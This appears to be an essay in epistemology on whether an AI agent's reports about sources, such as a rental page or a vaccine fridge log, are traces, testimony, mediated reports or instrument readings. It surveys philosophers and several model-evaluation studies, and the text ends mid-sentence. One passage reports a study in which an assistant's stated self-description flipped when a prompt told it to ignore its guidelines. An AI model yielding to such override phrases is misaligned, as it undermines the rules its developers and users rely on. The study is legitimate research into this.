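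In ordinary use this may do little harm. PhoneArena points out that the same side of the moon always faces the earth, so software can easily learn what should be there, and suggests that users may be getting an image of the moon more than a photo of it. The added craters will usually be roughly where the real ones are. But such a picture is poor evidence of anything new. If a fresh crater appeared tonight, the software might well replace it with the surface it had learned.

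A fridge's temperature can vary from night to night, and the nurse consults the log to find out whether last night was abnormal. An agent that fills in normal temperatures will therefore be wrong on the nights the nurse most needs to know about. So the moon dispute counts against the simple version of the trace view, which requires only that a real object lie somewhere in the report's causal history. The report has to be a trace of this particular log, in the respect the nurse asked about.

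### Lopes on practices that restrict the process

The philosopher Dominic Lopes argues that photographs can be good evidence even though rendering can add craters. He accepts that a photograph results from registering light and then rendering an image, and he thinks people do this for many purposes, of which knowledge is only one. When knowledge is the aim, they follow norms that restrict the process so that the picture tracks the features of the scene independently of anyone's beliefs. For historical reasons, this restricted practice shaped how cameras were designed and used, and people came to see it as the nature of photography itself.

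Some of Crippen's examples show people enforcing such norms. Reuters dismissed a senior photo editor and removed Adnan Hajj's photographs from its site after finding that some were digitally altered. Nepal banned climbers who had doctored photographs to show themselves on the summit of Everest, though nobody would have punished a painter for showing them there. Crippen uses these cases to argue that photography is defined by what it has come to mean to people, but they support Lopes's view at least as well.

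On this account, the moon pictures are not necessarily fraudulent. A phone that beautifies the moon is part of the practice of making attractive pictures, and the problem arises when someone offers the result as evidence. Language models are also used in many practices. The same model may write a bedtime story and report on a vaccine fridge, and the nurse's trust in the report is reasonable only if suitable norms governed the reporting.

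Lopes's reply gives the trace view its most defensible form, but agents still lack the physical limits that help enforce camera norms. Abell notes that photographers have few ways to misrepresent shape, because doing so takes something like a distorting lens. A developer can instruct an agent to report only what is on a page, but the instruction is one more input to the model. It makes some errors less likely, but they can still arise in the same way. Developers have to test whether a given set of instructions restricts the process enough.

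### Reference and causation

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026), a study of language models, sets two conditions for a machine's statement to count as evidence for its content, and such a test would have to show that both are met. The statement must refer to the thing in question, and that thing must play a part in producing the statement. Šekrst illustrates the second condition with a tape of someone saying that it is raining. Even if the speaker was honest, a listener who plays the tape today learns nothing from it about today's weather.

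Šekrst studied models' self-reports, particularly about whether they are conscious. She examined two families of small models whose developers had published their training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurred in one early training corpus of 383 billion tokens. It occurred about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues that developers later used to turn a model into an assistant. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst concludes that such statements are good evidence about the training data, and that nobody has shown that they depend on the inner states they describe. She leaves open whether much larger models would behave the same way.

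Reports about pages and logs are easier to assess than reports about inner states, because people can inspect the source. Reference fails if the agent fetches the page for the wrong flat, because the tenant will think the report describes the right one. To check causation, the clinic could edit a copy of the log so that no reading exceeds 8 °C and repeat the request. If the agent gives the same answer for both versions, the warm readings did not affect its answer. To check a report about an inner state, researchers first have to identify the state by some means other than the model's reports of it. Šekrst cites one experiment of this kind, in which a researcher inserted known concepts into a model's internal activity and the model reported them about 20 per cent of the time.

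The two conditions, like counterfactual dependence, apply to each claim in a report separately, and they also apply to people. Šekrst takes the causation condition from the philosophy of testimony, where a speaker gives evidence about the rain only if the rain is among her reasons for speaking. A photograph of a wet street also meets this condition. So even if the clinic proved that the warm readings shaped the agent's answer, it would not know whether the nurse had received a trace, like a photograph, or testimony.

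## The view that reports are testimony

In *Photographically based knowledge*, Cavedon-Taylor (2013) offers a way to tell testimony from other kinds of evidence by comparing photographs with handmade pictures. He argues that photographs give people perceptual knowledge, while handmade pictures give them testimonial knowledge, the kind they get when someone tells them something.

A painting can count as testimony even though the painter says nothing, because a handmade picture shows only what its maker took to be there. Someone who learns from a watercolour that a harbour had two piers relies on the painter to have counted them correctly and not to have left one out to improve the view. As Magnus explains the argument, a painting can therefore pass on only what the painter knew, while a photograph may also contain details that went unnoticed.

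The case for treating an agent's report as testimony starts from the same idea. The nurse who reads "in range all night" gets the agent's interpretation of the log, much as the visitor gets the painter's interpretation of the harbour.

### The agent's reading of the source

Any description selects features of its subject and categorizes them. A photograph of the overnight chart would leave the nurse to decide whether three points slightly above the line matter. Anyone who writes "in range all night" has to decide that first, along with when the night began and whether one warm reading counts as leaving the range. Similarly, the tenant's agent classed "considered case by case" as permission, but another reader might have taken it as a reason to phone the landlord.

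The agent's mistakes also resemble a reader's mistakes. Walton imagined a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene. He thought it obvious that someone reading the printout would not be seeing the scene, even though the description doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. According to Magnus, part of Walton's explanation was that people who rely on words may confuse a house with a hearse, while people who look are more likely to confuse a house with a barn. The error in the tenant's report fits neither pattern, because "considered" and "allowed" neither look nor sound alike. They suggest similar things about the dog's chances, and people make that kind of mistake when they retell something they have read.

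Exact copying does not remove this interpretation. Magnus describes pasting a photograph of a funny hat onto a photograph of Lincoln. Each part keeps its mechanical link to what it shows, but the arrangement can mislead a viewer into thinking that Lincoln wore the hat. Suppose a rental page lists a €300 deposit for every tenant and states in another paragraph that dogs are welcome. An agent that reports "dogs allowed with a €300 deposit" has copied both facts correctly, but a tenant who reads the report will think the deposit is for the dog.

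On this argument, a painting counts as testimony because the painter's beliefs about the harbour determine what it shows. If agents have no beliefs, however, their reports are unlike the painting in this respect, and anyone who wants to count them as testimony needs an account of testimony that does not depend on a speaker's beliefs.

### Learning from a speaker's words

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives such an account in her book *Learning from Words*. Her statement view is that hearers learn from a speaker's words, whereas on the usual view they learn from the private beliefs those words express. Fraser retells Lackey's best-known example in a review with the same title as the book.

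In Lackey's example, Stella is a fourth-grade teacher and a creationist who admits that the evidence is overwhelmingly against creationism and believes it on faith. She thinks a teacher has a duty to present whatever the evidence best supports, so after some research she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Lackey holds that they now know it, although Stella neither knows nor believes it. Stella's testimony about human origins is reliable even though her beliefs about them are not, and the children depend only on her testimony.

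If Lackey is right, a hearer needs only reliable statements from a speaker. An agent without beliefs could provide them, and unlike a teacher who doesn't believe her own lesson, it would have no contrary belief to keep out of what it says.

Lackey counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends to convey information or if others reasonably take the act as conveying it, according to Freiman (2024) in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. The second condition does not depend on the speaker's intentions, so it covers Sylvia Plath's diaries, which she did not write for readers and which were published after her death. The nurse can reasonably take "in range all night" as conveying that the fridge stayed in range, whatever the agent intends, if it intends anything.

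Freiman points out that Lackey restricts testimony to persons, which excludes machines, because persons unlike other sources of belief have "all sorts of different intentions, desires ...". Plath fits this restriction even if she had no readers in mind. So a defender of AI testimony has to accept Lackey's account of how hearers learn but reject her restriction to persons. The example of Stella gives some support for this. Her sense of duty matters there because it keeps her statements in line with the evidence, and a developer might achieve the same result in an agent through training and testing.

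Fraser objects that Stella's beliefs are irrational as well as unreliable, because she deliberately ignores strong evidence. A hearer who noticed this would have reason to doubt what she says. Her pupils don't notice, but he thinks this shows only that hearers are fallible, not that Stella is reliable.

The objection seems too strong, because a person can hold irrational beliefs about a subject and still teach it accurately from a textbook. But it does identify a requirement, since the children learn from Stella only if she keeps her convictions out of the lesson. The tenant's agent may have failed to meet this requirement by letting a pattern from other people's listings into its report of this listing.

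### Recent defences of AI testimony

Freiman traces the exclusion of machines to three assumptions about testifiers. They must intend to testify, others must be able to assess them as rational and responsible, and it must be possible to trust them. Trust here means more than reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier argued that a machine we rely on can disappoint us but cannot betray us, as a person we trust can.

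Freiman agrees that conversational AIs lack all three features, and he proposes a concept of "AI-testimony" that does not require them. The output must state a proposition or allow people to infer one. An AI must have generated it, with no human directly involved in producing or delivering it. Receiving it must also feel similar to receiving the same thing from a person, which is a matter of degree. These conditions distinguish an agent's report from a recorded railway station announcement and from a text message that a phone reads aloud, which is still the sender's testimony. A fridge alarm that displays "door open" does not qualify either, because its designers wrote the words.

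Others think AI output can count as testimony without a special category. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (*Dianoesis*, 2026), Weng Hong argues that Freiman's related idea of "quasi-testimony", halfway between people and technical objects, is unnecessary. Weng Hong defends AI testimony on grounds that do not put humans at the centre, and proposes norms for the problems that accepting it would bring.

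Philosophers have worked out in detail when people may believe what others tell them. *Can Machines Testify?* (Cummins, 2026), an undergraduate research paper, explains that none of this work applies to beliefs people form by using a language model if the model's output cannot be testimony. Cummins argues that requiring a testifier to be human, or even alive, reflects intuitive bias rather than anything in the structure of testimony.

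After removing a biased condition, we still have to decide which conditions to keep. If they were so weak that the fridge's temperature display also counted as testifying, calling the agent's report testimony would not help the nurse work out how to check it. Lackey's second possibility is nearly that weak, because people reasonably take a display of "5.1" as conveying a temperature. Only the requirement of an act of communication excludes the display, and it is unclear whether an agent performs such an act.

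The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that readers care primarily about the mind behind the words and that language models' text has none. That is plausible for a letter of condolence but less so for the fridge report, since the nurse wants to know about the vaccines and would be content with the same accurate sentence from anyone. Similarly, Stella's pupils are learning about human origins rather than about Stella.

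DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that language models can be credible experts under the right conditions but not credible testifiers of the ordinary kind, so a belief based only on their word is unjustified. Their reports can still count as testimony, because a stranger with no known record also testifies, and many philosophers think we need further reasons before believing such a person.

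Some accounts challenge the classification of an AI agent's reports as testimony. Some of them make testimony depend on a speaker's assurance. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) hold that a machine's assertions can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) is more cautious, and models AIs as testifiers because they function like human experts and advisers in some contexts.

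### Whether a source without knowledge can pass it on

An older objection is that testimony only passes knowledge from one person to another, so a speaker who has none cannot supply any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces much of this view's appeal to a comparison with memory. Just as people cannot remember something they never knew, it seems they cannot learn from a speaker something the speaker does not know.

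As Baggio states the principle in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, if a hearer knows something and believes it solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, then the speaker knows it too. It is called "counter-closure" because the reasoning runs backward, from the knowledge someone ends up with to the knowledge it must have come from. If the principle is true and agents know nothing, then no user gains testimonial knowledge from an agent.

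Baggio rejects this principle. He begins with a similar one about reasoning, that people can know a conclusion they infer from a premise only if they know the premise. The philosopher Ted Warfield gives a counterexample in which a man reads 2:58 on his watch and infers that he is not late for a meeting at seven. The time is actually 2:57, so the man does not know his premise, that it is 2:58, but he surely knows that he is not late.

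In another example, a false premise does more harm. A student thinks her classmate Nogot owns a Ford, so she infers that someone in her class owns one. Nogot doesn't, but another classmate does, so her conclusion is true by luck. According to Baggio, the difference is that the man with the watch could rely instead on the nearby truth that it is about 2:58, while the student would have no such truth to rely on.

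Both patterns can arise with agents. Suppose the agent reports a peak of 9.2 °C when the logged peak was 9.1 °C, and the nurse infers that the fridge went above 8 °C. She knows that it did, because the correct figure supports the same conclusion. But if the agent took the 9.2 from another clinic's log, and her own fridge happened to go above 8 °C that night too, her conclusion is true but she doesn't know it.

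For testimony itself, Baggio relies on Stella and on an invented medical system, HealthBot-X. For over five years, a man named Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis that no doctor can explain. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into the system, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. The doctors come to believe the diagnosis and confirm it. Baggio argues that Stella and HealthBot-X play the same role, since each draws on reliable sources and conveys the result without believing it. He concludes that a testifier's competence may depend on how well it fills that role, regardless of what it believes.

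The medical example is less clear-cut than Stella's because the doctors review the system's reasoning and run a test. Baggio answers that the doctors gain a basic understanding from the system alone, which the test then deepens. The nurse's situation doesn't have this complication because she relies on the report without checking anything.

In another of Lackey's cases, the speaker does believe what she says but is not justified in believing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an eye doctor warns Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred. She has good reason to doubt her eyes, so she does not know there was a badger. Fred has never heard about the drops and has good reason to trust her, and Lackey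 thinks he does come to know it. Similarly, an agent might receive a mistaken notice that the fridge log was incomplete, disregard it and correctly report three warm readings. The nurse, who never saw the notice, would seem to be in Fred's position.

Defenders of transmission can fall back on a weaker principle that requires only the first person in the chain to know. Stella is then not a counterexample if the scientists behind her textbook knew about *Homo erectus*. The tenant's case also fits, because the landlord knows the pet policy, and his knowledge could reach the tenant through a faithful report from an agent that knows nothing.

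The fridge example is harder to reconcile with the weaker principle, because a correct report would have taught the nurse about three warm readings that nobody knew of. A defender of the principle can agree but add that she would have learned of them from an instrument, just as she would from the display. The example refutes the principle only if the agent's report is testimony, which is the point in dispute. The same reply applies to HealthBot-X.

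One of Baggio's other examples avoids the circularity. A laboratory technician analyses a patient's data and writes a report for the doctors. She interprets the data reliably, but she distrusts conventional medicine so deeply that she doesn't believe her own conclusions. Nobody knows the result when she writes the report. The doctors can apparently learn it from her report, which hardly anyone would call an instrument reading. If so, testimony can produce knowledge that no one had before.

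This result helps the testimony view but weakens the argument from painting with which it began. That argument relied partly on the claim that a photograph, unlike a painting, can teach people something its maker didn't know. The technician's report can do this too. If we accept her case, the fact that the nurse learns something new isn't evidence that the agent worked like a camera, but we also can't define testimony by what its maker knew. The comparison with painting now rests only on selecting and classifying, which the technician does without believing the result and an agent might do without believing anything.

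Someone could still object that the agent does not testify, because nobody can hold it to a norm. Baggio responds that a heart follows no rules and bears no blame, yet we can judge whether it pumps blood, and whether it does so in the normal way and reliably. He thinks that people can judge an AI system's health information by similar standards, and that these are enough for testimony. But they apply equally well to a thermometer. To exclude the thermometer, Baggio would need to rely more on something else he mentions, such as the system's interpretation of data from which the doctors would otherwise learn nothing.

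### Taking a photograph on trust

If relying on someone's honesty were enough to make evidence testimony, the testimony view would be true but uninteresting, because photographs would count too. People usually have to trust whoever shows them a photograph. The philosopher Regina Rini, who writes about deepfakes (convincing fabricated recordings), suggests that still photographs may already have become testimony. Any picture might now be a forgery, so a viewer who learns from one depends on the honesty of the person presenting it.

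Magnus replies that Rini conflates whether people should believe a kind of evidence by default with what kind of evidence it is. His example is an official blueprint. If such blueprints are almost always accurate, it is sensible to believe them unless there is a reason not to. But a blueprint still depends on what the drafter believed about the building, so it remains testimony however much people trust it.

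Relying on a photograph can also require someone's word without making the photograph testimony. People at home needed the explorer's word only that his photographs of the dinosaur were genuine. Fakes can make photographs harder to rely on, but they don't change what a genuine photograph is.

An agent could send the tenant a screenshot of the rental page along with its report. If she can't open the page herself, she has to trust the agent, or the company that runs it, that the screenshot is genuine. Once she accepts that, she can read "considered case by case" for herself. But she has to rely on the agent's judgment for the word "allowed" in the report. She might trust the screenshot and the report equally, and with equally good reason if the agent had a good record, but she would be trusting the agent for different things.

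Magnus's reply also implies that making agents more accurate would not turn their reports into photographs. If "in range all night" were correct 999 times in 1,000, the nurse would have an excellent reason to believe it, as she would with an official blueprint. But Magnus counts the blueprint as testimony because the drafter's beliefs shaped it, and he counts an AI-generated portrait of Lincoln as mechanical because it was not shaped by anyone's beliefs about Lincoln. A defender of the testimony view can use his distinction between how much to trust a report and what kind of evidence it is, but must reject his test for the kind of evidence, which is whether someone's beliefs shaped the content.

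## The view that reports are neither

An agent's report comes in sentences, unlike most instrument readings, but it has no human speaker, which most accounts of testimony require. Several philosophers have therefore proposed a different description. We can compare their proposals by what the tenant and the nurse would do differently under each one, because a new name helps them only if it changes how they check a report.

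### A third category

Before he defined AI-testimony, Freiman proposed adding a third kind of belief, technology-based belief, to the existing two. A belief is technology-based if a non-human source delivers its content in natural language. He preferred to keep testimony human because extending it to machines would require philosophers to rethink trust and knowledge as well.

The nurse's belief that the fridge stayed in range is technology-based by this definition. If the fridge alarm displays "door open" and she believes it, that belief seems to be technology-based too, so the category doesn't distinguish the agent from the alarm.

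In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) objects that Freiman only sketches the category and does not say when a technology-based belief would be justified. Ian Bell's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, makes a similar complaint about AI-testimony. After naming the phenomenon, we still have to find out how its features affect what people may believe.

A definition can also leave out cases that matter. In one of Bell's examples, a student asks several language models an essay question, picks one answer and hands it in. The professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. The essay may not count as AI-testimony, because a human was directly involved in choosing it. Similarly, if a clerk ran the fridge agent three times and forwarded the most reassuring answer, the report might not count either, even though the nurse would have most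 reason to worry in that case.

Freiman wanted a concept that would let people examine both the system and the content of its sentences. That is sensible, but it doesn't tell the nurse what to look for in either.

### Taking a report at face value

Iizuka classifies beliefs by what the user does with the output. If someone reads that dogs are allowed and believes it, they regard the source as a testifier, but if they form a different belief from the same words, they regard it as an instrument. People can also regard each other as instruments. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and so calls the clear sky yellow. A researcher who has studied him hears "yellow" and correctly believes that the sky is blue.

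The man can be wrong and still be useful to the researcher, as long as he is stable. If a clock always runs ten minutes fast, its owner can work out the correct time, but not if it is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. Iizuka noticed a fairly stable fault in ChatGPT's translations of philosophy into Japanese. It often translated the technical term "defeat" with words for losing, or for losing a lawsuit, and a translator who knows this can correct it. Such habits are easier to discover in a chatbot than in a person, because users can repeat a question with small changes without being rude, and they can share what they find.

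When users take reports at face value, their own judgment can still filter out some errors. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 reports are true, and a user can tell true from false 90 per cent of the time. She will accept 54 of the true reports and 4 of the false ones, so about 93 per cent of her resulting beliefs will be true. In Iizuka's general formula, *a* is the proportion of reports that are true and *b* is the probability that the user judges a report correctly. The proportion of true beliefs is then

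*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If *b* is one half, this reduces to *a*, so a user who can only guess gains nothing by filtering. The tenant is close to guessing, because she hasn't seen the page and "dogs allowed with a €300 deposit" sounds like an ordinary listing. The nurse may do worse than guess, because she is more likely to question a report of warm readings than one of a normal night, and the false report she received was of a normal night.

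A user who wants to treat the agent as an instrument should therefore study its habits, for example by testing it on pages whose pet policies she already knows. She can correct for the error if the agent always writes "allowed" when a page says "considered case by case", but not if it does so unpredictably.

Iizuka takes these checks from existing accounts of when instruments and testimony justify belief. The photograph and testimony views both assign a kind to the report itself, but on Iizuka's account the same sentence can be testimony for one user and an instrument reading for another. The tenant could even take the €300 at face value and give less weight to the word "allowed". But she can't use Iizuka's scheme to decide which attitude to take until she knows the agent's habits.

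### Modelling the agent as a testifier

Bell recommends that philosophers reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. The method relies on the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of good analogies in science. The model and the thing modelled must share observable features, and those features must be what gives the model the property in question. The two must also have no known difference that would stop those features from producing the property in the thing modelled.

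Bell's main illustration comes from Amber Ross, who asks when people may defer to an AI system that they can't understand. Patients reasonably defer to doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, so opacity alone doesn't rule out deference. Doctors have intentions and AI systems presumably don't, but patients' reasons for deferring don't seem to depend on the doctor's intentions.

The imagined person can be as odd as the system is. For a medical AI system with a flat manner, Bell suggests imagining a doctor or nurse who lacks normal emotional responses. The nurse at the clinic could imagine a colleague who answers only what she is asked and may have received only half the log without noticing. The nurse would ask which pages this colleague saw and how well the colleague had done with earlier logs. She wouldn't ask whether the colleague was sincere, because Bell lists sincerity among the human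 traits with no counterpart in AI systems.

Bell accepts that the comparison helps less directly with questions about how a system is built, such as what kind of training it had. This limits the comparison's use for agent reports. Thinking about a colleague may prompt the nurse to ask whether the whole log arrived, but nothing she knows about colleagues would lead her to suspect a malformed search pattern.

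Otherwise the method and the testimony view lead to much the same checks. They differ on whether the agent really testifies, but a nurse who thinks it does will ask nearly the same questions as one who only assumes it for the sake of argument.

### Reports as props in make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that many users may already be pretending that someone has answered them. Most theories of meaning require a speaker who has intentions or follows conventions, so they imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* also defends that conclusion, on the ground that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. Mallory denies that users must therefore be deluded, because they may be treating the output as a prop, much as children treat a doll as a baby.

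This theory of props comes from Walton, who noticed that people can use make-believe to learn about real things. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the town is by imagining a boot.

Mallory applies this to pocket calculators. A calculator doesn't know the number system, but its users treat the marks on the screen as answers. They can rely on the marks because they correspond systematically to the correct results. People who use a Ouija board also play a game in which somebody answers questions, but they learn nothing about the world from the answers. So the nurse should find out how well the agent's sentences correspond to the logs it receives, as she would with any instrument.

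In *What do Large Language Models Represent?* (2025), Ruyant also treats conversation with a chatbot as fiction but draws a stricter conclusion. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of texts that are appropriate by its makers' standards, and that someone who takes its output as a direct description of the world is misusing it, like a visitor to Brussels who navigates with a map of Lisbon. One of Ruyant's reasons is that developers train language models on texts, not on the things the texts describe.

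It is hard to say whether the tenant misuses her agent in this way. The rental page is a text, and Ruyant accepts that language models are suitable for processing language. The agent may help her imagine an appropriate summary, but when she gives notice on her flat, she treats this imagined summary as a real one. Ruyant's account suggests that she should treat the report as a draft and check it against the page before adopting it. Ruyant also favours interfaces that show the probabilities of alternative wordings, which might reveal that "considered" was almost as probable as "allowed".

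The charge of misuse may weaken over time, because on Ruyant's own theory a model's proper use depends partly on its makers and on established practice. Companies now build agents to report on pages, and many people use them for that.

Mallory and Ruyant both treat chatbot output as make-believe but give users different advice. Mallory allows for relying on a system that works well, while Ruyant would have the tenant check the page. The make-believe account therefore doesn't settle how much checking a report needs. Mallory accepts this, and treats what chatbot output means and what people can learn from it as separate questions. For someone checking a report, Mallory's version gives the same advice as the instrument view, though it has a different theory of meaning.

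### Speaker, mediator and hearer

These proposals focus on the agent and the user, but the tenant also depends on the landlord, who wrote the page. *Hearsay viewed through the lens of trust, reputation and coherence* (Martini, 2017) points out that philosophers seldom discuss hearsay, even though schooling relies on it, since teachers pass on what they read in textbooks and newspapers.

Claveau and Turbide, in *Mediated Testimony, or the Epistemology of Reporting the Words of Others*, give the mediator a separate role. A mediator reports to a hearer what a speaker conveyed and adds informational cues. Their examples include journalism, social media and search engines, so it seems that software can fill the role.

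In the rental case, the landlord is the speaker, the agent is the mediator and the tenant is the hearer. The landlord conveyed that each dog would be considered individually and that the deposit was €300. The context includes the tenant's question about her dog. The cues could have included a quotation, a link or the date of the capture, but the tenant received none. The landlord wrote an accurate page, and the tenant understood "allowed" in its ordinary sense. The agent made the mistake by misreporting what the landlord had conveyed.

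These roles let us distinguish a report's faithfulness from its truth. If the page had read "dogs welcome" but the landlord had since stopped accepting dogs, the report "dogs allowed" would have been faithful to the page but false about the flat. If instead the landlord considers each case but always says yes, the agent's actual report would be true, even though it was unfaithful to the page.

The tenant can therefore check two things, by opening the page to see whether the agent reported it correctly and by asking the landlord whether the page is right. She couldn't tell this from the report, because "Dogs allowed", without "according to the page", is a claim about the flat.

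The photograph view also separates a letter's wording from its truth, but it requires a faithful report to preserve the words. A mediator can change every word as long as he keeps the content the same, so "your dog would need the landlord's approval" would have been a faithful report. To check it, the tenant has to compare meanings, and software that looks for matching text won't be enough.

The testimony view holds the agent responsible for whether dogs are allowed, while a mediator vouches only for what the landlord conveyed. An agent that faithfully reports an outdated page has succeeded as a mediator, even though the tenant ends up with a false belief. So for pages that people wrote, mediated testimony differs in substance from both the photograph view and the testimony view.

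A report may also have more than one mediator, as when Claude Code's main model passes on a second model's answer, "Yes, €300". The main model accurately reports what it received, so a tenant who compared the final report only with that answer would find nothing wrong.

Claveau and Turbide emphasise two principles for mediators, transparent relevance and measured gatekeeping. For an agent, these might mean explaining why it selected a passage and being careful about what it withholds. An agent that dropped the words "case by case" to keep its answer short would do badly on the second principle.

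### What a speaker said or would say

Ted Mark made a related proposal at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). He argues that language models can, at least in theory, reliably produce indirect reports, which state what some speaker would say in response to a prompt. "The landlord says that dogs are welcome" is an ordinary indirect report. According to Mark, a user is justified in believing a claim on the basis of a model's output if:

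- the speaker is an authority on the subject;
- there is an utterance in which the speaker asserts the claim;
- the model reliably reports the content of that assertion; and
- the user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

The agent's report of the deposit can meet all of these conditions. The landlord sets the amount and states it on the page, the agent copies it, and the tenant has seen the agent get twenty other listings right. The landlord is also an authority on whether dogs are allowed, and the tenant has the same experience of the agent. But the landlord never said that dogs are allowed, so the agent's report that they are fails the condition requiring an utterance.

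That requirement may be too strict as a condition of justification. The tenant can't see any difference between the two halves of the report, and her good experience with the agent might make it reasonable to believe both. The requirement is still useful as a check, because she can ask the agent for the sentence in which the landlord says dogs are allowed.

Mark's proposal also shows the difference between what a speaker said and what a speaker would say. A landlord who asks for a dog deposit would probably say that dogs are allowed. If the landlord only asked for the deposit, an agent that reports the landlord as saying dogs are allowed has made a false report, even though its prediction is reasonable for landlords in general.

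### A log without a speaker

Nobody asserted the temperatures in the fridge log, so the agent has no one's words to pass on. Sosa comes close to treating instruments as speakers by describing them as answering questions, though Mallory reads this as make-believe. Even if we treated the sensor as the speaker, it would have supplied only the 144 temperatures, not the claim that three of them were above 8 °C. A correct summary would therefore still fail Mark's requirement of an utterance.

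We could relax the requirement and let a mediator report whatever follows from the speaker's words. This would correctly allow "three readings above 8 °C" and rule out "in range all night". But the agent would still be counting and interpreting the readings itself, and the nurse needs to check that work.

The speaker could instead be imaginary, such as a competent technician who has read the log. This fits the idea of reporting what someone would say, but the nurse can't question an imaginary technician. She would have to check the report against the log, which she could do without imagining anyone. The people whose writing the model learned from can't be the speakers either. Freiman rejects that suggestion because they did not intend to testify, and none of them saw this log.

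So for the log, the earlier dispute remains over whether the agent speaks for itself or works as an instrument. That could change if a technician had written in the file "probe moved at 03:10, ignore the next three readings", and those were the three warm ones. An agent that reported "in range all night" might then be passing on the technician's judgment. The nurse would want to know that so she could ask the technician about it.

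John Greco compares several models of how people learn from generative AI in a talk listed in UC Irvine's programme for the same conference. One model treats the system as an external instrument and another treats it as an artificial agent. Greco suggests that different models may suit different technologies. The rental page and the fridge log need a finer division, because one agent could read both within a minute and only the page has a speaker.

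*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a test that applies to both. The test is whether a new discrepancy between an output and its target can still affect what a system produces. A system has corrective control only if it has live and sufficiently independent ways to detect and repair such discrepancies. A model may have learned in training that medical fridges usually stay in range, but it can't tell from this that one of them got warm last night. A short program that counts the readings above 8 °C can detect that the fridge got warm.

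Reynolds also predicts that comparing a model's answers with one another will help most when the problem is incoherence, while retrieval will help most when the system lacks access to a record. If the agent received only half the log, the nurse could ask it five times and get the same wrong answer each time, whether she thought of it as an instrument, a witness or a mediator.

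## Whether a report follows its source or the system's expectations

Asking an agent the same question five times shows how consistent its answer is, but not where the answer comes from. Testing that requires changing the source while keeping the model and the instructions the same. The clinic, for example, could remove the warm readings from a copy of the fridge log and ask again. Because models choose their words partly at random, the clinic would need several runs of each version before it could attribute a difference in the answers to the edit.

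The photograph view makes the strongest prediction about this source-swapping test, that a report should change whenever the relevant part of its source does. A camera pointed at a dog with five legs produces a picture of five legs, however many legs dogs usually have. The trace view is harder to refute, because a word that stays the same when the source changes is still a trace of something, such as the training data. Its defenders can use the test to find out what each word is a trace of.

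The testimony view allows for some failures, since human witnesses also miss what they don't expect. But a competent witness who is asked directly about an obvious change should notice it. If the agent is a mediator, its report should change when the page's wording does, even if the new wording is false. Someone who treats the agent as an instrument can tolerate failures that are regular enough to correct for.

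### Altered pictures of familiar things

Pictures suit this test because an editor can change one feature whose normal value everyone knows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of 91 animals to give each an extra leg, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They made similarly small changes to logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar designs. They then asked five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

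All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent across seven kinds of subject and 2.12 per cent on the animals. About three-quarters of their answers to the altered pictures would have been right for the normal versions. So a perfect score on ordinary pictures is little evidence that a model counted anything.

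The models in that experiment, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well out of date. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair differs only in the number of some part, for example a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Average accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the normal pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on the altered ones.

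Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9 per cent of the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. This matters for the testimony view because it means we would not excuse the models' errors in a human witness.

In 77 per cent of the errors, the model gave the usual number, whereas poor counting would have scattered the answers more widely. Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number for 64 to 67 per cent of pictures with something removed but only 22 to 36 per cent of pictures with something added. The experiment did not test contracts, but if the same pattern holds for them, an agent reviewing one is more likely to overlook that a standard clause is missing than that an odd one has been added.

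An unedited picture can also conflict with a system's expectations because the world has changed. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots a genuine photograph of Pope Leo XIV, taken at the Vatican in May 2025. Most recognised the place but misidentified the pope as one of his predecessors, usually Pope Francis. The testers suggest this may be because far more pictures of earlier popes have been published, but they could not confirm it.

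### Erasing a finding from a medical image

Editing a picture leaves marks, so a model could seem to respond to the intended change when it is responding to the marks. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) designed a test that rules this out in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They took 219 images, such as X-rays and pictures from colonoscopies, in which experts had marked a lesion (a patch of abnormal tissue). In one copy of each image, software filled in the lesion to look like its surroundings. In another, the same software filled in a patch of the same shape somewhere else and left the lesion alone. The question, for instance "Is there a polyp in this image?", stayed the same.

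They score a model by its evidence sensitivity gap:

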